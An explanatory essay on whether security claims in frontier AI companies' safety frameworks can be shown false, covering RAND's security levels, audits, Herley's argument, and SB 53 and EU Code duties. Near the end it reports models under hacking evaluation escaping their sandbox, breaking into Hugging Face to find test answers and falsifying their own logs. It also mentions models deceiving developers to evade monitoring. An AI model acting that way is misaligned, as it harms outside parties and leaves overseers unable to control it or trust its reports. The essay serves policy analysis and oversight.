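# Can the security statements in published frontier AI frameworks be checked?

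## What are these documents, and what do they say they protect?

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will tell whether a model has become dangerous, and what it will do if so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had written one by December 2025.

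The documents have different titles (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework) but much the same structure. The company names the abilities it would worry about, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model comes close to having one of these abilities, the company commits to stronger safeguards, and in most cases to holding the model back until they are in place. These safeguards nearly always include protection against theft of the model itself. METR found a passage on this in eleven of the twelve documents, all except the one from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

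Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish one, and signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) have a similar duty. So a statement about encryption or staff access, which a company might once have written as reassurance, can now be part of its compliance with the law. Readers can fairly ask whether anyone could show such a statement to be false.

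### Weights, and why a theft is final

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. The resulting file is terabytes in size for the largest models. Anyone with a copy of it and suitable chips can run the model without the developer.

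Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The research organisation RAND (2024), in the study of weight security on which most later work builds, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs is what matters. The only other thing a thief needs is the architecture, meaning the plan for how the weights fit together, and RAND's researchers thought an attacker might work that out from the weights.

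Theft also removes most of the safeguards a developer uses to keep a model from causing harm. Filters on requests and answers, and staff who close abusers' accounts, are part of the online service and don't come with the stolen file. The model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo this with further training. The developer cannot get the file back or disable the thief's copy, or any copies made from it.

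Models have already leaked on a small scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about two companies. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, while Meta was sharing it only with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and attributed the leak to an employee of an early customer. Both models leaked through people the companies had trusted with access rather than through expert hacking, which is relevant when a framework focuses on hostile states.

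RAND gives a practical reason, as well as the obvious one, for guarding the weights in particular rather than the training data or the source code. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are too large to memorize, and most people who use them at work don't need to read the whole file, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model but not copy it. Their size also makes theft easier to notice, because copying them out requires a large transfer.

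RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry. It excludes tampering, in which an intruder changes the weights without taking them, and misuse by customers through the model's ordinary interface. It also excludes models whose weights the developer has published, since nothing is left to steal. The security passages in the frameworks mostly cover the same threats as the study, though some developers also write about unauthorised modification.

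### Who might try, and RAND's five levels

Three kinds of attacker recur in this literature. Criminals might want to sell model weights, hold them for ransom or use them for fraud. Insiders (employees, contractors, a partner's staff) already have some of the access that outsiders would have to gain. State intelligence services have money and patience, and can use legal powers and human spies as well as hackers. RAND says that discussions of commercial companies often leave out state services, and argues that the national security stakes make it necessary to include them.

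How much protection is enough depends on which of these people a company is guarding against and what they could do with the model. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs more capable models with more capable adversaries. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned with individuals and fairly small teams, and recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the adversaries include groups backed by top-tier states, as well as malicious insiders up to and including the company's own chief executive.

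RAND's contribution was to give everyone a common scale. Its researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the category of attacker it should hold off:

- **SL1** can probably thwart amateurs.
- **SL2** can probably thwart most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
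- **SL3** can probably thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4** can probably thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means the routine work of strong state services.
- **SL5** could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions.

RAND's weakest attacker, the amateur, is one person with general security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. Its strongest is roughly a thousand specialists who work for years on a single operation with up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure a state has built over decades. The words "probably", "plausibly" and "most" in the list reflect RAND's caution, so even SL5 does not guarantee that a theft would fail.

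The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed ways of gaining access to model weights, looked for real-world examples of each, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. The published scores are rough averages of the replies, and the interviewees sometimes disagreed sharply. The study describes the five categories as thresholds along a continuum, so there is no clear boundary between an SL3 attacker and an SL4 one.

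RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a set of measures that a company aiming for that level should have in place. A security team can compare its own measures with the benchmark. But the levels describe attackers, and nobody issues certificates for them. When a developer writes that its security is in line with SL3, that is its own judgement unless it names someone else who made the assessment.

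### What certificates and audits attest

Other labels in these documents come from outside organizations. The most common are ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-171, and it is easy to read too much into them.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for running an information security programme. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls to address them and keep the programme under review. An accredited certification body audits the programme and issues a three-year certificate, with yearly checks in between. The certificate shows that the programme meets the standard within a stated scope, but not that the scope includes the model weights or that any one control would stop an attacker.

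A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The company writes the description of the system and controls being examined, and it usually shares the full report only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. The auditor's opinion in a Type II report covers that description and the past period tested, not how the controls will work later.

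NIST SP 800-171 is a list of security requirements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for contractors holding sensitive but unclassified government information. Its second revision has 110 requirements. NIST does not certify contractors. A contractor may assess itself, or an outside assessor may do it where a defence contract requires that, so if a company says only that it meets 800-171, readers can't tell who checked. A good result applies to the systems that hold the government's information, not to model weights stored on other systems.

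None of the three assessments establishes which attackers would fail, which is RAND's question. They check whether a company has sensible arrangements and keeps to them, which is useful to know and much easier to audit. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, that it has achieved ISO/IEC 42001. This is a standard for managing AI responsibly, not the similarly named security standard. Anthropic also says there that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the results available in a separate "Trust Center."

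### The current documents

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute has collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that he could retrieve, up to about September 2026. The table draws on the catalogue published with that collection in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) and covers the six developers whose wording matters most for what follows.

| Developer | Document | Version | Date | Purpose |
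|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 2 | 24 July 2026 | Legal compliance |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | First | 28 May 2026 | Legal compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Single document |
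| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 7 April 2026 | Single document |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 revision | February 2026 | Single document |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | No number | 30 June 2026 | Single document |

OpenAI and Microsoft each have a document titled "Frontier Governance Framework", but the two are unrelated. Meta's document was previously titled the Frontier AI Framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, called its document the Risk Management Framework until 30 December 2025, when it published a text under the present name, two days before SB 53 took effect. Of the other six developers in the collection, Naver issued a new version in July 2026, while the texts from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA date from between July 2024 and February 2025.

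The dates matter too, because some of these texts change quickly. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026, and its website lists every version since September 2023. Google DeepMind lists four versions in two years, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was still the latest in July.

OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the oldest text in the table and the most likely to change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early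 evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anyone who quotes the framework should therefore give the version.

### Why some developers keep two

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary document and a separate one for regulators. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI (2026) similarly calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that exceed legal requirements, and describes the Frontier Governance Framework as applying the relevant parts to particular regulatory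 obligations.

One practical reason is that the documents define terms differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while its compliance framework uses the statutory definition, which sets specific thresholds. The documents also cover different dangers. The voluntary policy is organised around chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, a wider class of weapons that includes nuclear ones, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's compliance framework covers nearly the same dangers.

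The split between voluntary policy and compliance document determines where to find security statements and how much weight to give them. Both companies put their account of security for regulators in the compliance document. Anthropic's voluntary policy mentions RAND's SL4, but in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. That mention does not describe Anthropic's present defences.

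Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no such companion document in Zhu's collection, so a single document serves both purposes, and legal requirements can change what it promises. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need improving. The February 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve months. In the change log, as Zhu quotes it, Microsoft explains the change as aligning "with regulatory obligations".

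## When can a security statement be shown false?

Microsoft promises to discuss its framework at least every twelve months. If a year passes without a discussion, someone at the company will know that it has broken the promise. By contrast, a theft wouldn't show that a company's claim of "strong" protection is false if the company never said what strong protection would prevent.

A statement is checkable if a named kind of observer could make an observation that would show it to be false. Software engineers have long asked for something similar. The software requirements standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, calls a requirement verifiable if a finite, cost-effective process can show that the software meets it, according to the summary in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008). *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard* (Meyer, 2011)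 quotes some of the standard's examples. It counts a requirement as verifiable if it says the program must produce its output within 20 seconds 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds always, but not if it says "works well" or "shall usually happen".

Meyer, a computer scientist, objects that nobody can fully test the second requirement either, because no finite number of tests can establish "always", and the 60% can't be tested until someone states the assumptions about probability behind it. The point about "always" matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the requirement is false, since a single output that takes 31 seconds would show that it is.

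### The five parts

The following invented company statement could be shown false: "Throughout 2026, no more than 50 people at any one time had permission to copy the weights of any model we sell, as our outside auditor can confirm from our access records."

Suppose a company states that at most 50 people will have permission to copy the weights of the models it sells at any time in 2026, as checked by an auditor with the access records. The statement specifies a scope (the weights of every model sold), a property (permission to copy them), a threshold (50 people), a time (all of 2026) and an observer (the auditor). If the auditor finds 51 names on the list for 3 March, the statement is false.

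A statement that no more than 50 people have permission to copy a model's weights is hard to show false if its terms are vague. If it covers only "weights", without saying which model or which copies, an auditor who finds 300 people with permission hasn't disproved it. The company can reply that those people work on an older model, or that the copy at its cloud provider doesn't count. If the statement says "sensitive access" instead of "permission to copy", the company can dispute which access is sensitive. If it says "a small number" instead of "no more than 50", a company with several thousand staff can claim that 400 is a small number.

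Omitting the period a statement covers is a subtler fault. "No more than 50 people have permission" may describe only the day of publication, in which case a company that shortened its list the night before and restored it a week later has written nothing false. The problem is worse for a promise such as "We will reduce the number to 50", which, with no date, cannot be shown false on any particular day because the company may still do it later.

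If the auditor were cut from the statement, a fifty-first name on the list would still make the statement false, but nobody outside the company could see the list.

### Who could notice

That last case is a reason to grade statements by who is in a position to catch them out.

The lowest grade is *false in principle*. A single unauthorized copy would make the statement "Nobody has ever copied our weights without permission" false. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so a careful thief may be the only person who knows about the copy.

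The middle grade, which includes the sentence about 50 people, is *detectable by an insider or auditor*. Employees could find the extra name, and so could an outside auditor or a regulator with the power to demand records, though employees and auditors may have signed agreements not to talk about it. Even a regulator can find it hard to prove a statement false. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the software company SolarWinds of defrauding investors by overstating its cybersecurity practices. The Hacker News reported that the two sides jointly asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025, so the accusation was never tested at trial.

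The highest grade is *detectable by the public*. If a company writes that it will publish a security report by 30 June each year, anyone can check on 1 July whether it did. A theft also sometimes becomes public because the thief posts the model's weights online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

An auditor can detect anything the public can. The grade also depends on what the company publishes, not only on the statement's wording. If the company in the example published its auditor's findings in full, an outsider could discover the fifty-first name without seeing the access records. A high grade means that the statement, if false, would probably be exposed before long, not that it is true.

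### Outcome, control and attestation statements

Security sentences in the frameworks are of three main kinds, and different things refute them.

An **outcome statement** is a claim about what attackers cannot do, such as "Criminal groups cannot steal our weights." A theft refutes it if somebody notices the theft and can tell that criminals, rather than, say, a state service, carried it out. A test attack by a red team, specialists whom the company hires to break in, can also refute it. If the team steals a dummy file that the company guards exactly as it guards the weights, the statement is false, and the test has caused no loss.

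A **control statement** is a claim that a particular safeguard is in place, such as "We encrypt every stored copy of the weights." One unencrypted copy refutes it, and the person who finds that copy will usually be an insider or an auditor. A theft of the weights does not by itself refute it, because the thief may have bribed an employee who held the key to an encrypted copy.

A security statement is easier to show false if it covers every case. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made the possibility of refutation the mark of a scientific theory, distinguished claims about all things of a kind from claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a black swan shows "all swans are white" is false, but nobody can show that "unicorns exist" is false, because there is always somewhere else to look. "We use encryption to protect our weights" is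 closer to the claim about unicorns, since one encrypted file makes it true. An auditor who could search all of the company's storage might in theory show it false by finding no encrypted file, but hardly any company would fail that test.

An **attestation statement** is a claim that an outside body has certified or reviewed something, such as "An accredited body has certified our security programme to ISO 27001." The quickest way to refute it is to ask that body, which knows whether it issued the certificate and whether the certificate has expired. A SOC 2 report is harder for an outsider to check because it is confidential. Attestation statements are often the easiest of the three kinds to check, but they provide the least information about theft.

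Writers often join two kinds of statement in one sentence, as in "Two people must approve every export of the weights, which prevents theft by any single employee." A single export with only one approval would show the first half to be false. The second half is an outcome statement, and it could be false even if the first half were true. For example, one employee might copy the file in a way that did not count as an export, and the company could still correctly say that its approval rule had been followed.

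### Herley's asymmetry

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) works out which security claims observation can refute. He defines Y as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is not in Y, but no observation can show that a system is in Y, because someone may still break into it later.

To say that a measure is *sufficient* is to claim that every system with the measure is secure, so one successful attack on such a system refutes the claim. To say that a measure is *necessary* is to claim that every secure system has it. Refuting that would require producing a system without the measure and showing that it is secure, which nobody can do. "This system is insecure" can't be refuted for the same reason. Herley mentions having used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen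 years without incident. That doesn't contradict a security adviser who calls such passwords unsafe, since somebody may guess the password tomorrow.

A deadline makes it possible to show such a prediction false. "Someone will guess this password by the end of 2027" is false if no one has guessed it by then, but without the date, someone could always guess it later. This is why time is one of the five parts above.

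Herley then tries several ways around the problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of goals, which people can observe. A breach can still show that the list was not enough, but nothing can show that an item on it was unnecessary. Another is to say only that a bad outcome *can* happen without the measure, which is uninformative because it is true of anything the measure alone rules out. A third is to claim that a measure improves security without being essential. But if people with the measure fare no better than people without it, its defenders can reply that the event it protects against has not happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks.

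The remedy Herley accepts is to state definite conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because no one can ever establish that the attacker was motivated enough. Relabelling the claim as a "best practice" doesn't help, because it then gives no reason for the measure.

Herley argues that, in practice, safeguards pile up because a new kind of attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. The main example is password advice. A person with 100 accounts who followed the rule to use a separate random 40-bit password for each would have to remember about 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies the result to organisations, where managers can easily justify adding a control, but anyone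 who proposes removing one faces an objection that no evidence can defeat.

Despite this result, a claim in an AI framework that the developer's safeguards are enough to stop a given attacker can be shown false. A critic's claim that a developer's security is inadequate can't be, unless the critic predicts a theft by some date. Nor can a standard-setter's claim that every developer needs a certain measure. RAND's lists of measures for each security level are useful as advice, but if they were read as a claim that a developer lacking one of the measures will lose its weights, no observation could refute it.

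Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. This is less certain for stolen model weights than for an emptied bank account, whose owner soon finds out. A spy who copies a developer's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice.

### Replies

Some security researchers hope to prove mathematically that a system is secure instead of waiting to see whether it fails. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof is about a mathematical model, and that observation is needed to tell whether a real system matches the model. They still value proofs, because a proof narrows the doubt to a short list of assumptions.

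The microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of code and came with 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that it kept secrets confidential, as Böhme (2024) recounts in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*. Four years after that proof, researchers published the Spectre attack, which infers secrets from tiny differences in processor timing, something the proof had not covered. Böhme is fairly hopeful because each successful attack shows exactly where a claim was too broad, so defenders can repair both the system and the claim, then look for the next failure. On this view, a security claim is always provisional. Pavlovic had already written in *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) that "every security claim has a lifetime."

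*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) is a more hostile reply, based on philosophy. It criticises Herley and van Oorschot by name for relying on an outdated picture of science. Since Thomas Kuhn's work in the 1960s, Spring and his colleagues write, philosophers have largely given up the idea that scientists advance by refuting logical statements one at a time. Biologists and sociologists mostly explain things by describing mechanisms, and they judge explanations on many kinds of evidence, including case studies. Evidence can conclusively refute a claim only if the claim has a strict logical form, which useful claims in those fields tend to lack. Spring and his colleagues want security researchers to work as biologists and sociologists do. They keep one piece of Herley and van Oorschot's advice, that people should make their claims explicit.

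This seems a good objection to using refutability to test whether security research is a science. It is a weaker objection to asking what would make a sentence in a compliance document false. Such a sentence is a company's account of its own conduct, and a regulator cannot enforce it without knowing what would make it false.

Part of the objection does carry over because, as Popper knew, people can argue about whether an observation refutes a claim. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Suppose a file that behaves like a developer's model appears online. The developer might answer that someone trained an imitation on the model's replies, or that a customer leaked a version it held legitimately, and either answer could be right. A developer that had written down beforehand what it would count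 as theft would have less room to choose an interpretation afterward.

Herley and van Oorschot make a similar point about vague claims in general. Every Scotsman who takes no sugar in his porridge counts as evidence for the claim that no true Scotsman takes sugar, but one who takes sugar doesn't refute it, because nobody has defined "true". They recommend stating in advance what evidence would refute a claim, because this forces the author to make it precise.

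The remaining reply is to collect data. Herley accepts that a claim of better outcomes can be refuted if researchers can compare people who use a measure with people who don't. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of this type, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Some effects are large. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations that harden their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Other results conflict. Requiring a second proof of identity at login cut break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it was the weakest of eleven controls. The review attributes part of the gap to uneven roll-out, and concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. A true control statement can therefore be a poor guide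 to the outcome.

Data of this sort will be scarce for model weights because there are few developers to compare and few known thefts. According to Herley, if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably need to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure works.

### What a quiet year is worth

With only one developer to watch, all an outsider has is its record. Some arithmetic shows how little an unblemished record proves.

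Suppose a developer claims there is a 5% chance that its weights will be stolen in any one year, and a sceptic puts the chance at 30%. Suppose also that half of all thefts are discovered, whoever is right. The probability of a year with no discovered theft is 1 − (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.975 if the developer is right and 1 − (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.85 if the sceptic is right. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.15, so someone who began with even odds between the two should favour the developer by only 1.15 to 1 after one such year.

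Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor, 1.147. Reaching 20 to 1, or roughly 95% confidence, would take about 22 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 1.147). Three quiet years, about the age of the oldest framework, would bring the odds to about 1.5 to 1.

A detected theft is much stronger evidence than a year without one. Its probability in a given year is 0.025 if the developer is right and 0.15 if the sceptic is right, so it favours the sceptic over the developer by 6 to 1. It would offset the evidence from about thirteen years without one.

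The result depends heavily on how many thefts come to light:

| Share of thefts that come to light | Odds gained from one quiet year | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.36 | 10 |
| Half | 1.15 | 22 |
| A quarter | 1.07 | 46 |
| A tenth | 1.03 | 118 |

The share may differ between observers. If a developer detects half of all thefts and announces half of those, the second row applies to its security team and the third to the public.

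The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is quite true, because attackers have more reason to try as models become more valuable, and an intruder who is inside the network at the end of one year is probably still there at the start of the next.

The assumption that both sides have the same known detection rate is even shakier. A developer that is bad at stopping thieves is probably also bad at noticing them. Suppose the 30% developer would catch only one theft in ten, while the 5% developer would catch half. Then the two would have almost the same chance of a quiet year (0.97 against 0.975), and it would take more than 580 quiet years to reach 20 to 1. If the weaker developer caught fewer than one theft in twelve, a quiet year would count in the sceptic's favour.

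Red-team attacks avoid the detection problem because the testers know whether they got the file, which puts these attacks in the top row of the table. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on the developer's account and 30% on the sceptic's, ten failures are enough to favour the developer's account by 20 to 1. A company can commission ten attempts in much less time than it would take to wait 22 years. The attempts have to be independent, so having the same team try the same trick ten times would not be enough. A hired team also lacks a state service's budget and its freedom to bribe and threaten the staff.

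## What do SB 53 and the EU Code oblige developers to say about security?

A developer that learns its weights have been copied usually has good reason to keep quiet, so whether anyone else finds out that a security statement was false depends a good deal on what the law requires companies to record and report. California's SB 53 is a short statute that binds every large developer. In Europe, companies may sign the longer EU Code as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

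### One item out of ten

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The seventh is its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

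No other item deals with protecting weights. The company must describe its approach, but SB 53 sets no minimum for the approach or the description. A company that wrote, "We protect unreleased weights with industry-standard measures proportionate to the risk," would arguably comply, even though no observation could show the sentence to be false. It would not have to state a checkable limit, such as allowing no more than 50 people to copy the weights.

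Analysts who briefed the California Assembly on SB 53 wrote that it took "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The Legislature nevertheless wrote in its findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The state's Department of Technology must review each year whom the law should cover, and the Legislature told it to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", but set no such requirement for the frameworks.

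SB 53 also does not define "unreleased", so the scope of its security duty is unclear. Elsewhere in the statute, a model's "release date" is the day the company launches it, but companies often sell access to a launched model while keeping its weights private, and those weights are still worth stealing. The natural reading is that the duty covers any weights the developer has not published, though a company that wanted to write as little as possible could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale. Under either reading, the duty does not cover an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own machines, because that person neither modifies nor transfers the weights.

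### False statements and broken rules

A false security statement can violate SB 53. The law bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and bars large ones from making one about how they carry out their frameworks. The ban also covers statements outside the framework. When a large developer launches a model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the steps it has taken to fulfil the framework for that model, so every launch produces a new, dated statement that could turn out to be false.

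The ban exempts a statement "made in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer might write that criminal groups cannot steal its weights after its red team fails to steal a dummy file. If a criminal group then stole the weights, the statement would be false, but the developer would probably not be penalized for making it.

A developer can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework, and the Legislature included no good-faith exemption for this. If a developer promises two approvals for every export of the weights and mistakenly allows one export with a single approval, it has failed to comply. It is harder to see how a company could violate a prediction about what criminals will do. Precise statements about controls therefore carry the most legal risk, and a company's lawyers can lower that risk by making them vaguer.

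American courts treat vague and precise security statements differently. They call a boast "puffery" if it is too general for anyone to rely on, and a company can't be liable for it. In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed the Securities and Exchange Commission's claims against SolarWinds over press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's attention to security in general terms. He let the fraud claims proceed over a "Security Statement" on its website, which described particular practices, including password rules and limits on access, that the SEC alleged the company did not follow. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the statement was false. The words "materially false or misleading" in SB 53 resemble the wording of securities law, so a California court may well draw the same line. If it does,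 the company that wrote about "industry-standard measures" will face less legal risk than the one that gave a figure of 50 people.

### Redactions, changes and fines

A developer may redact parts of a document it publishes under SB 53 where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It does not have to send that information to anyone, so the attorney general would have to demand it.

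These rules help an investigator only if the developer wrote something precise. If a company never put its access limit into the framework, it has no such text to redact or retain.

SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not define "material". Because publication can follow the change, a developer could drop a safeguard up to 30 days before its published framework shows it.

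The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute gives no method for counting violations, so 300 unencrypted copies of a model might be one violation or 300. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the sum is too small to deter anyone. Her article is based on the records of The Midas Project, a watchdog group. When she wrote it, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so $1 million was about 26 minutes of revenue.

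### A theft that injures nobody

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One of the definition's four parts covers unauthorised access to model weights, modification of them and "exfiltration" (copying them out), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

The rest of the definition adds little:

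- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about counts, but the statute sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts if it does so outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This might catch a model that copied out its own weights. It would not catch a spy or a bribed employee.

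Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An ordinary model theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt somebody, so the deadline doesn't apply before then, even if a terrorist group is about to use the stolen model.

Press summaries have sometimes made the reporting duty sound broader than it is. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as covering access that leads to "injuries or damages". SB 53's whistleblower provisions do include property damage in a second definition of the same term, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition helps determine which employees are protected, not what the company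 has to report.

SB 53's whistleblower rules matter for checking security statements. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a suspected violation of SB 53, and may not retaliate against one who does. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee who found 51 names on an access list limited to 50 could report it despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. A systems administrator without those responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

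Even a theft that did qualify would not become public through the reporting system. Developers file their reports through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's older data breach rule, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches.

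A developer that knew of a theft could lawfully say nothing, so for a reader in California, a year without an announced theft is weaker evidence than it seems that none occurred.

### How the state reads the definition

The Office of Emergency Services has had one prominent chance to apply the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. According to KQED, SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

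The statute excludes only deception that arises in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that outside investigators found the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The incident was therefore arguably reportable, if it also showed the required increase in catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". If the office reads the part about deception so strictly, it is unlikely to read the part about weights broadly enough to cover a theft without victims.

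### The Security Goal

Independent experts drafted the EU Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), and the European Commission released it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that July. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

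Signatories to the EU Code must write a framework that contains "a high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures". For security, the framework must also give a high-level description of the safeguards a signatory would need at each tier of risk. The Code therefore calls for general statements, as does SB 53, which requires only an approach.

Unlike SB 53, the EU Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies the kinds of attacker its security is meant to withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, and it must take account of what the models can do now and will probably be able to do soon. A reader who knows the goal can ask whether the security measures fit it. But the signatory decides which other attackers to expect, and it could decide that it doesn't expect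 the strongest state services. Because the goal is a statement of intention, a theft by criminals would show that the company fell short of it without showing that the statement was false.

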